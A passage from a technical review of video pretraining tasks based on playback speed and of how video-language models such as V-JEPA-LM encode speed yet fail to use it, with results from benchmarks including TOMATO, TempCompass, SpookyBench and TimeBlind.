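| *ASCNet* | S3D-G | 45.3% | 75.0% | 29.7 |

Results for S3D-G show why baselines matter when comparing gains from pretraining. Trained from scratch, the network scored 73.8% in Benaim and colleagues' set-up but 45.3% in *ASCNet*'s, partly because Benaim and colleagues gave it 64 frames per clip instead of 16. *ASCNet*'s pretraining added 30 points, which brought the network barely above the score Benaim and colleagues got without pretraining.

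The three R(2+1)D rows are the fairest comparison because they all start from about 56%. They end within four points of one another, although the pretraining videos differ. Speed prediction with same-video matching does as well as *ASCNet*'s two matching terms.

SpeedNet's two rows also show that better speed recognition doesn't always mean better transfer. SpeedNet detected sped-up clips less accurately with I3D than with S3D-G, but pretraining improved I3D by 14.1 points on HMDB51 and S3D-G by only 2.4. I3D probably had more room to improve because its starting point was weaker.

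Searching for similar clips shows SpeedNet's features more directly, because it involves no further training. Benaim and colleagues found that the closest clips tended to share a type and speed of movement more than an action class. For example, a clip of a girl moving her hand back and forth and up and down was close to one of a hand drummer. On UCF101, the closest training clip had the same action label as the test clip only 13.0% of the time. *ASCNet*'s appearance task reached about 45% in the same kind of search, though with a different network.

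In this kind of search, Wang and colleagues got better results from an earlier layer than from the last one. With features from C3D's second-to-last pooling layer, the closest clip had the right label 31.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the last pooling layer. The last layer may have become specialised in speed and less able to distinguish actions. Fine-tuning can undo this specialisation, so results after fine-tuning don't show everything that pretraining left in the features.

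### Equivariance instead of invariance

Matching differently timed clips of a video encourages features that are invariant to time. *Time-Equivariant Contrastive Video Representation Learning* (Jenni and Jin, 2021) trains a network to keep timing information. Suppose one clip shows a dive at 1× and another starts a second later at 2×. An added network combines their features into a vector, ψ, that describes how the two clips differ in time. If two clips of a gymnast differ in the same way, their ψ should match the ψ of the dive clips. The loss has the same contrastive form as before, but it uses ψ in place of z and pushes it away from the ψ of pairs whose timing differs in other ways.

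This makes the features equivariant, since they have to change in a recognisable way when the timing changes. The network also classified each clip's speed and direction, and whether two clips overlapped or which came first. Results on UCF101 separate the contributions:

| Training | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Same-video matching | 54.2% | 73.4% |
| With the equivariance loss | 63.4% | 77.0% |
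| With the timing classifiers | 71.8% | 83.0% |
| With both | 74.1% | 83.7% |

Jenni and Jin present the contrast between 54.2% and 74.1% as invariance against equivariance, but most of the difference comes from the timing classifiers, which add 17.6 points on their own. The equivariance loss then adds another 2.3. With the equivariance loss and speed as the only classification task, the linear probe scored 69.0%, and the direction and order tasks added the remaining five points. The results strongly favour keeping information about time, but not speed in particular.

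### Speed and intention

Speed features may be especially useful for judging whether someone meant to do something. A person who sits down slowly seems to intend it, while a person who drops suddenly into a chair seems to have fallen. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) give this example in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*. They collected 20,338 clips from online compilations of mishaps and pretrained a network to tell whether 16 frames came from a video sampled at 4, 8, 16 or 30 frames per second. A linear probe then classified one-second windows as intentional, unintentional or containing the moment when things start to go wrong.

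Features from speed-based pretraining gave 53.4% accuracy, almost the same as features from a network trained on Kinetics action labels (53.6%). Pretraining a network to predict a clip's features from its surroundings gave 50.0%, pretraining it to sort shuffled clips gave 49.8%, and using no pretraining gave 48.2%. A classifier given only the amount of motion scored 44.0%, so the speed features probably contain more than the amount of motion.

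The advantage was larger for finding when an action goes wrong. The probe on speed features came within a second of the right moment in 65.3% of videos, compared with 47.8% without pretraining and 69.2% with Kinetics labels. People agreed with one another 88.0% of the time. When Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned the networks instead, the Kinetics-trained one became more accurate than the speed-trained one on the three-way classification, at 64.0% compared with 61.6%.

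A fall is faster than sitting down, so the speed of a movement is legitimate evidence of whether it was intentional. But a network that confuses this with playback speed could classify a slow-motion fall as intentional. Psychologists have found that slow motion makes actions seem more deliberate to people too. Playing the test clips at half speed would show how often the probe mistakes a slowed fall for an intentional action.

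### Tasks for every frame

Dave, Jenni and Shah (2024), in *No More Shortcuts*, argue that timing tasks have been too easy because the network gives only one answer per clip. In their tests, a network identified a clip's skip rate (its sampling stride) with 96% accuracy and recognised whether its frames were in order with 99%, which leaves little more for it to learn from either task.

They replaced these with tasks that need an answer at each point in an eight-frame sequence. In one, a program swaps up to half of the frames for others from the same video, and the network identifies the frames that are out of place. In the other, each gap between neighbouring frames is randomly set to 1, 4 or 8 frames, and the network predicts the size of each gap. Accuracy fell to 87% on the order task and 55% on the skip-rate task.

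Requiring many answers per clip instead of one improved the features. Linear-probe accuracy on UCF101 rose from 86.42% to 89.29% for the order task and from 86.71% to 88.12% for skip rate. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because seven gaps also give the network seven labels per clip instead of one. A harder task does not always help. When Yao and colleagues increased the number of speeds from two to four, action recognition accuracy rose from 68.3% to 69.9%, but adding a fifth speed lowered it to 67.9%.

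Dave and colleagues also looked for a shortcut by training networks on patches 32 pixels across. The patch network identified 52.3% of the gaps, compared with 57.9% for a network given the whole picture. They then cropped and resized each frame separately, so that a patch no longer showed the same spot throughout. The patch network fell to 33.1%, which is chance for three choices, but the whole-picture network still scored 56.8%. Separate crops also improved the features, raising the linear probe score from 87.80% to 89.90% when both tasks were used.

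A patch can be a valid cue, since it may contain a moving hand. The more interesting result is that the whole-picture network lost so little performance. Cropping each frame separately shifts everything in the picture by an arbitrary amount, so displacement between frames becomes a poor guide to the time between them. The network must have used something more robust, such as changes in pose, or lined up the frames by their backgrounds.

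The skip-rate task added little once the network could find misplaced frames, raising linear-probe accuracy from 89.29% to 89.90% on UCF101 and from 58.28% to 58.70% on HMDB51. A misplaced frame also changes the gaps on either side of it, so finding one may already require sensitivity to frame spacing.

### Changed conditions

None of these gains shows that the final classifier relies less on speed or on static cues. Dave and colleagues' static features alone reached 89.11% on UCF101, and adding the temporal features raised this only to 91.50%. Pretraining can also improve a classifier by giving it better features for recognizing static cues, such as a swimming pool. During fine-tuning, the classifier then learns whatever cues predict the labels, including slow motion if one class has more of it.

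*A Large-Scale Analysis on Contextual Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested several pretext tasks under other kinds of change, including RSPNet, which learns to compare the speeds of clips instead of naming them. After pretraining on 50,000 Kinetics videos, RSPNet scored 78.0% on UCF101, compared with 46.2% for Yao and colleagues' method. The 46.2% is below the 55.8% Yao and colleagues got from the same type of network without pretraining, so the benchmark's training conditions may not have suited some methods.

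RSPNet also did best when Kumar and colleagues switched the pretraining videos from Kinetics to Something-Something V2. CVRL, which matches clips of the same video, lost about 40% on UCF101 after this switch. Learning this invariance may have made CVRL depend more on appearance, but the result may not hold for other methods that use the same approach.

When the test clips contained pixel noise, R(2+1)D lost 70.1% of its accuracy after Yao and colleagues' pretraining, 68.8% after RSPNet and 78.4% after CVRL. ShuffleNet, a smaller network, lost 22.8%, 28.6% and 51.9%, respectively. Robustness therefore depends heavily on the network as well as the pretraining task. Dave and colleagues' features performed well on shifted, noisy and compressed frames. Neither set of tests changed the playback speed.

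Jenni and Jin reported results at two speeds on Diving48, a dataset of dives that differ mainly in their movements. With updated labels, accuracy was 71.2% at 1× and 76.2% at 2×. But the untrained network also improved, from 50.7% to 64.3%, probably because a 2× clip covers more of the dive. These results compare two classifier setups and do not test one classifier at an unfamiliar speed.

To test what speed-based pretraining leaves in the features, researchers could compare a network pretrained to predict speed, one pretrained to match clips across speeds and one without pretraining. They would fine-tune all three on the same normal-speed clips, then test them at 0.5× and 2× and on frozen clips. They could also fine-tune the networks on clips whose speed predicts the label, then test them on clips where that pairing is reversed. The network pretrained to predict speed might well do worst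 on the reversed clips, because its features already encode speed.

### Speed tasks beside masked prediction

Most recent video pretraining uses masked prediction, in which a network fills in hidden parts of a video. VideoMAE reconstructs the hidden pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) predicts the features of the hidden parts instead, and its network was trained on more than a million hours of video. *Video-STLayout Pre-training* (2026) lists pace prediction among earlier pretext tasks and describes masked prediction as highly successful.

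Dave and colleagues' results can be roughly compared with VideoMAE's, using transformers of the same size. With a linear probe on Something-Something V2, their features scored 27.0% and VideoMAE's scored 23.1%. After fine-tuning on HMDB51, their network scored 64.1% and VideoMAE scored 73.3%. Timing tasks may therefore produce features that work better without fine-tuning, while masked prediction may provide a better starting point for it. However, Dave and colleagues' network started from an image network pretrained on ImageNet, which could explain some of its advantage with a linear probe.

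It is unclear whether a speed task adds anything when a network already learns by masked prediction. Filling in a hidden part of a moving scene requires some estimate of how far things move between frames, so the features may contain apparent speed without a separate task. The rest of their content depends on what the network learns to predict. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a network that learns to predict another's features also inherits that network's biases. If the target features mostly describe the scene, masked prediction may do little to reduce reliance on static cues.

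*TrackMAE* (2026) trains a network to fill in hidden content and to predict how far tracked points move. That distance gives only apparent speed, so playback-speed prediction could still contribute a sense of what pace is natural for the moving object. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to add playback-speed prediction to masked prediction while keeping the network, the videos and the amount of training the same.

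## Video-language models that encode speed but do not use it

Even if pretraining leaves speed in an encoder's features, a larger model built on that encoder may give answers that don't depend on it. *V-JEPA-LM* tests this in video-language models by comparing a linear probe's predictions from the video features with the whole model's answers to the same questions about speed.

### From video features to an answer

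A video encoder turns frames into tokens, each a list of numbers that describes one patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. A connecting layer, or bridge, converts each list to the length the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the video tokens with the question. For a multiple-choice question, the answer is the option letter with the highest score.

The encoder in V-JEPA-LM comes from the V-JEPA family of masked-prediction networks. It turns 32 frames into 9,216 tokens, which the bridge reduces to 1,024. The team kept the encoder fixed and trained the bridge and the language model.

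Developers usually train such models on captions and question-answer pairs, rewarding them only for predicting the right text. Few of these texts depend on speed. In one version of the team's training mixture, 1.6% of the examples contained a word or phrase such as "faster" or "slow motion". The model could predict even some of those without using motion, for example by learning to write "slow motion" whenever a balloon bursts.

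A simplified example shows how features can contain information that the answer ignores. Suppose a clip's features, z, consist of one number for the scene and one for speed. The model prefers one answer to another according to the score

s = g·z

where g is a pair of weights set by training. If g = (1, 0), speed has no effect on the answer. A linear probe fits its own weights to the same features, so it can choose (0, 1) and read the speed perfectly.

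### Where the speed signal drops out

The main test uses 180 clips from Something-Something V2. Each question shows a clip twice, one copy above the other, and asks whether the upper copy moves faster, slower or at the same speed. Both copies have the same number of frames, but the faster one covers a longer part of the clip. The speeds differ by a factor of 1.6, 2.5 or 4, or not at all. Each clip has three versions, which makes 540 questions. Guessing would score 33.3%.

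The table compares two models, each with about two billion parameters and partway through training. One trained only on the usual captions and questions, and the other also trained on retimed clips, which is the team's remedy.

| Measurement | Captions and questions only | With retimed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the encoder | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Linear probe after the bridge | 83.5% | 91.2% |
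| Linear probe where the language model answers | 47–54% | about 96% in later layers |
| The model's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

The first model gave the same answer for a clip and its retimed version 89% of the time. Each of the three answers is correct equally often, so a model that always chose the same one would score 33.3%.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on labelled examples from the test set, although the team always scored it on clips it hadn't trained on. The first model had never trained on stacked copies, so some of the gap could come from the unfamiliar task. But the same kind of model also did badly on speed questions in another format, from the TOMATO benchmark. Adding retimed clips raised its score there by 62.9 points, so it can't have scored above 37.1% without them.

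Speed information may still have been in the language model's video tokens even though the probe's result dropped from 83.5% to about 50%. After the bridge, the probe used tokens from the whole clip, but inside the language model it used only the position from which the model answers, and the speed information may not have reached that position.

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, distinguish two reasons for wrong answers. Either the model never encodes the relevant signal, or it encodes the signal but something else overrides it, such as a user's false claim or an expectation about how events usually unfold. They ran linear probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model. When a signal was overridden, the probes could recover it from the encoder, but their accuracy fell to chance in the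 late layers of the language model. When the model had not encoded the signal, accuracy stayed near chance at every stage. A change to the later layers could restore the right answer only if the signal had been encoded.

The V-JEPA model trained on captions is closer to the first case, though nothing need have overridden the speed signal, since training did little to reward using it. The second case resembles the result for SigLIP, an encoder that learned to match images with captions and processes each frame separately. On the speed questions, a linear probe reached only 36.4% accuracy on SigLIP's features and no more than 40% at any later stage, with or without retimed clips in training.

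### Retimed clips with different answers

The remedy adds 509,193 altered examples to the usual training data and makes them about 6% of the total. Besides stacked copies, these include clips that speed up or slow down halfway through and clips that play entirely in slow motion, at normal speed or as a time-lapse. Further examples reverse, mirror or rearrange clips. The program that alters a clip also sets the correct answer, so the speed questions need no human labels.

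The program balances the answers so that, on average, each scene appears equally often with each answer. In clips of someone pouring tea, the upper copy is the faster one as often as the slower one, so recognising the tea does not help. The program also gives all frames evenly spaced timestamps and balances the lengths of the correct options, which removes two other ways to guess.

To see why balancing works, write the features of the fast version as c + d and those of the slow version as c − d. Here c is what the two versions share, including the scene, and d is what changes with speed. Suppose a model must answer "fast" or "slow" and starts with all its weights at zero. The first training step moves the weights towards the features of the "fast" example and away from those of the "slow" one:

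(c + d) − (c − d) = 2d

The scene cancels, and the model learns from the difference in speed. Speed augmentation, as in T-RECS, gives both versions the same label, such as "jump", so the first step moves the weights towards both:

(c + d) + (c − d) = 2c

Speed now cancels out, leaving the scene, the poses and anything else the versions share. The same two clips can therefore train a model to ignore speed or to use it, depending on their labels. But random speed factors only weaken the link between speed and label, as in the earlier two-class calculation.

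This calculation covers only the first step of a very simple model, so the team also measured what influenced the full models' answers. They split the score that favours one answer over another into a part that a clip shares with its retimed version and a part that differs between the two. On the questions with new speed ratios, the differing part accounted for 2% of the squared score before the remedy and 98% after it.

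### New ratios and outside benchmarks

By the end of training, the V-JEPA model answered 98.7% of the speed-ratio questions correctly. The SigLIP model, with the same retimed clips, scored 34.8% at the earlier stage and 55.7% at the end. An image encoder can therefore support some speed comparisons, but the language model has to learn to compare separate frames, which seems to take much longer.

The team also replaced the altered examples with questions about whether a clip plays forwards or backwards. The model trained this way answered 95.9% of those questions correctly on new clips. But the training barely helped on speed questions from outside benchmarks, where the model scored 34.0%, compared with 33.4% for the model trained only on captions and ordinary questions.

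Several tests make it unlikely that the V-JEPA model memorised particular ratios or layouts. Training used copies at equal speed, at ratios of 2:1 and 3:1, and at small ratios up to 1.4. The model scored 97.2% at a ratio of 1.6 and 99.4% at both 2.5 and 4, none of which appeared in training. It also scored 98.5% on speed questions made from Kinetics-700, a dataset not used in the speed training. When the team repeated a single frame throughout, the model's average over six test sets, some of them about direction or camera movement, fell from 95.0% to 37.9%.

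In another test, the two copies played one after the other instead of side by side, and V-JEPA-LM had to identify whether the motion sped up or slowed down. It scored 93.9%, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger open-weight model without this training, scored 51.9%. Always answering "speeding up" would score 50%, because only two of the three options were ever correct. Qwen3-VL-8B got both orders of a clip right only 21.7% of the time, compared with 87.8% for V-JEPA-LM.

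The speed questions from outside benchmarks come from *TempCompass* and *TOMATO*. Many of those in *TempCompass* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) show a clip with a sped-up or slowed-down copy above or below it. The V-JEPA-LM training data uses almost the same construction with different footage. Shangguan, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,484 questions for *TOMATO*, 210 of them on velocity and frequency. The questions cover 1,417 videos, 805 of which they recorded or generated themselves.

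| Encoder | Gain on TOMATO speed questions | Gain on TempCompass speed questions |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 62.9 points | 21.8 points |
| SigLIP | 41.9 points | 0.3 points |

V-JEPA's gain on TOMATO is the best evidence that the training transfers beyond stacked clips, and it accounts for about two thirds of the model's total improvement on that benchmark. But SigLIP gained two thirds as much as V-JEPA, even though its features worked poorly for the speed-ratio questions. Much of the TOMATO gain may therefore come from learning to compare object positions across frames, or learning how to answer such questions, without needing V-JEPA's particular features.

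### Natural speed or the amount of motion

The V-JEPA model may answer these questions by comparing how much the picture changes between frames. The team's frame-difference audit of 300 training examples of each kind supports this possibility. The faster of two stacked copies always had the larger average difference. When the speeds were equal, the two averages were within about 25% of each other in 92.5% of examples. Pixel differences also matched the label for 97.7% of clips that sped up and 95.0% of those that slowed down.

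A short program with no information about people or objects could therefore answer most of these questions. The labels are correct, because a faster copy does change more from frame to frame. But both copies show the same scene from the same distance, so comparing them doesn't require knowing how fast tea normally pours. The optical-flow rule in Wu and colleagues' test of speed changes had the same advantage. Judging the speed of a single clip is harder, as Gemini 2.5's poor estimates of playback speed showed.

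The new ratios do not help separate the two explanations, because a model that compares amounts of motion would handle any ratio. The Kinetics clips and the copies played in succession do not help either. TOMATO's varied footage might help, but someone would have to run a pixel-difference baseline on its 210 questions.

The training data does include some questions about natural speed. In 11,790 examples from first-person kitchen videos, the model has to classify a single clip as slow motion, normal speed or time-lapse. But none of the six held-out sets tests this ability.

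Repeated frames are another possible cue. If the faster copy covers a whole four-second clip and the slower copy moves at a quarter of its speed, the slower copy covers one second. Filling that second with 32 different frames requires footage at 32 fps or more. At a lower frame rate, some frames repeat, and a model could identify the slower copy from the pauses. The audit does not check for this.

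One encoder measurement makes it a serious possibility that repeated frames, rather than motion, reveal a clip's speed. *V-JEPA-LM* used eight pairs of clips to find the direction in which an encoder's features move when a clip plays at half speed, then used that direction to classify new clips. VideoMAE scored 100%, which the paper presents as a sign that VideoMAE's features change consistently with speed. But as Benaim and colleagues argued for SpeedNet, some clips look natural at either speed, so a perfect score suggests that the classifier relied on a false cue. Yet a linear probe on VideoMAE scored only 76.8% on the same kind of task, which is hard to explain if repeated frames gave the answer away.

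The team also removed eight speed-related directions from the V-JEPA model's video tokens. Accuracy on clips that speed up or slow down, including some played backwards, fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. It fell only to 97.2% when they removed random directions that carried about as much of the signal, so the model does use the speed-related ones. But the team found those directions by playing clips at twice the speed, which also changes the amount of motion and possibly the number of repeated frames. The result doesn't show which of these the directions represent.

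A better test would give the copy that plays faster the smaller displacement. For example, a researcher could shrink the upper copy to half its size and play it 1.5 times as fast as the lower one. Objects in the upper copy would then move 0.75 times as many pixels per frame as those in the lower copy. A model that compares displacement would classify the upper copy as slower, while one that follows the action's progress would classify it as faster. High-frame-rate recordings would also avoid repeated frames.

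### SpookyBench

SpookyBench, introduced in *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), tests a more basic ability, recognising a shape from motion alone. In each of its 451 videos, every frame looks like random black and white noise. When the video shows a word, the noise inside the letters moves one way and the noise around them moves the other. As in Ilic's noise videos, the content is visible only while the video plays. People identified 98% of the videos correctly, while every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

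Three people and four of the models then viewed 120 of the videos at reduced frame rates:

| Frame rate | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fps | 0% | 0% |
| 5 fps | 12.8% | 0% |
| 10 fps | 59.4% | 0% |
| 20 fps | 95.0% | 0% |
| 30 fps | 95.6% | 0% |

Sparse sampling could explain a failure at 1 fps, where people also fail, but not a failure at 30 fps. However, the models' scores start at zero and cannot fall, so the test cannot show whether the models are sensitive to frame rate.

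Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the failure to architecture, citing two models that still scored 0% after they fine-tuned them on 400 of the videos. They also calculated where the motion changes direction and drew those boundaries onto the frames. This raised Qwen2-VL-7B to 51.5% and GPT-4o to 59.1%, so both could recognise many of the shapes when they didn't have to extract them from motion.

Another possible cause is the small size of the noise specks, which are only one to three pixels across in videos 960 pixels wide. If a model shrinks the frames before encoding them, neighbouring specks blend together and much of the motion disappears. The drawn boundaries would survive because they are larger. Testing the models with coarser noise would help settle this.

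V-JEPA 2 gives another reason for doubt. Upadhyay and colleagues trained it to detect whether a clip contained moving foreground noise, and it stayed near chance. They present this as a limit of networks that process individual frames, but V-JEPA 2 processes frames together, and a related encoder supported 86.7% accuracy on speed ratios in ordinary footage. Either separating two moving noise patterns is a very different task, or the signal had already disappeared from the input.

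In both cases, the poor results on SpookyBench look more like a failure to encode motion than a failure to use it. If the encoder's features don't contain the moving shapes, training on retimed clips is unlikely to help.

### Speed questions for other models

Recent results suggest that many models still do poorly on speed questions. In November 2026, the V-JEPA-LM team tested ten open-weight models on the new speed ratios, and they scored between 32.2% and 39.3%. *VideoVera* (2026), also from November, reports scores of about 26% to 33% on TOMATO's velocity and frequency questions. One model answered 56.6% of the direction questions correctly but only 26.2% of those about velocity and frequency. With 210 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so small differences between the models mean little.

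In *TimeBlind*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial models with pairs of videos that share the same objects and background but differ in timing. For example, someone walking in a park gradually speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. A model answers two questions about each video and gets credit only if all four answers are correct. Guessing would succeed 6.3% of the time, while people succeeded 98.2%.

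On questions about how an event unfolds, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.3% and GPT-5 scored 32.4%. These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual answers because a model must get all four answers right to score. If the four answers were independent, 37.3% would correspond to about 78% accuracy on each. The category also includes direction, duration, repetition and force, so the scores do not measure speed alone. Newer models have since replaced both.

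Some of the errors came from sparse sampling. Across all categories, increasing the input from 1 to 5 frames per second raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 48.2% to 56.2% and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 51.0%. At 10 frames per second, the scores fell to 49.7% and 49.3%, even though the extra frames should have made changes in speed easier to measure. Without access to the models' internal features, researchers cannot tell whether the models failed to encode the speed information or encoded it but did not use it in their answers.
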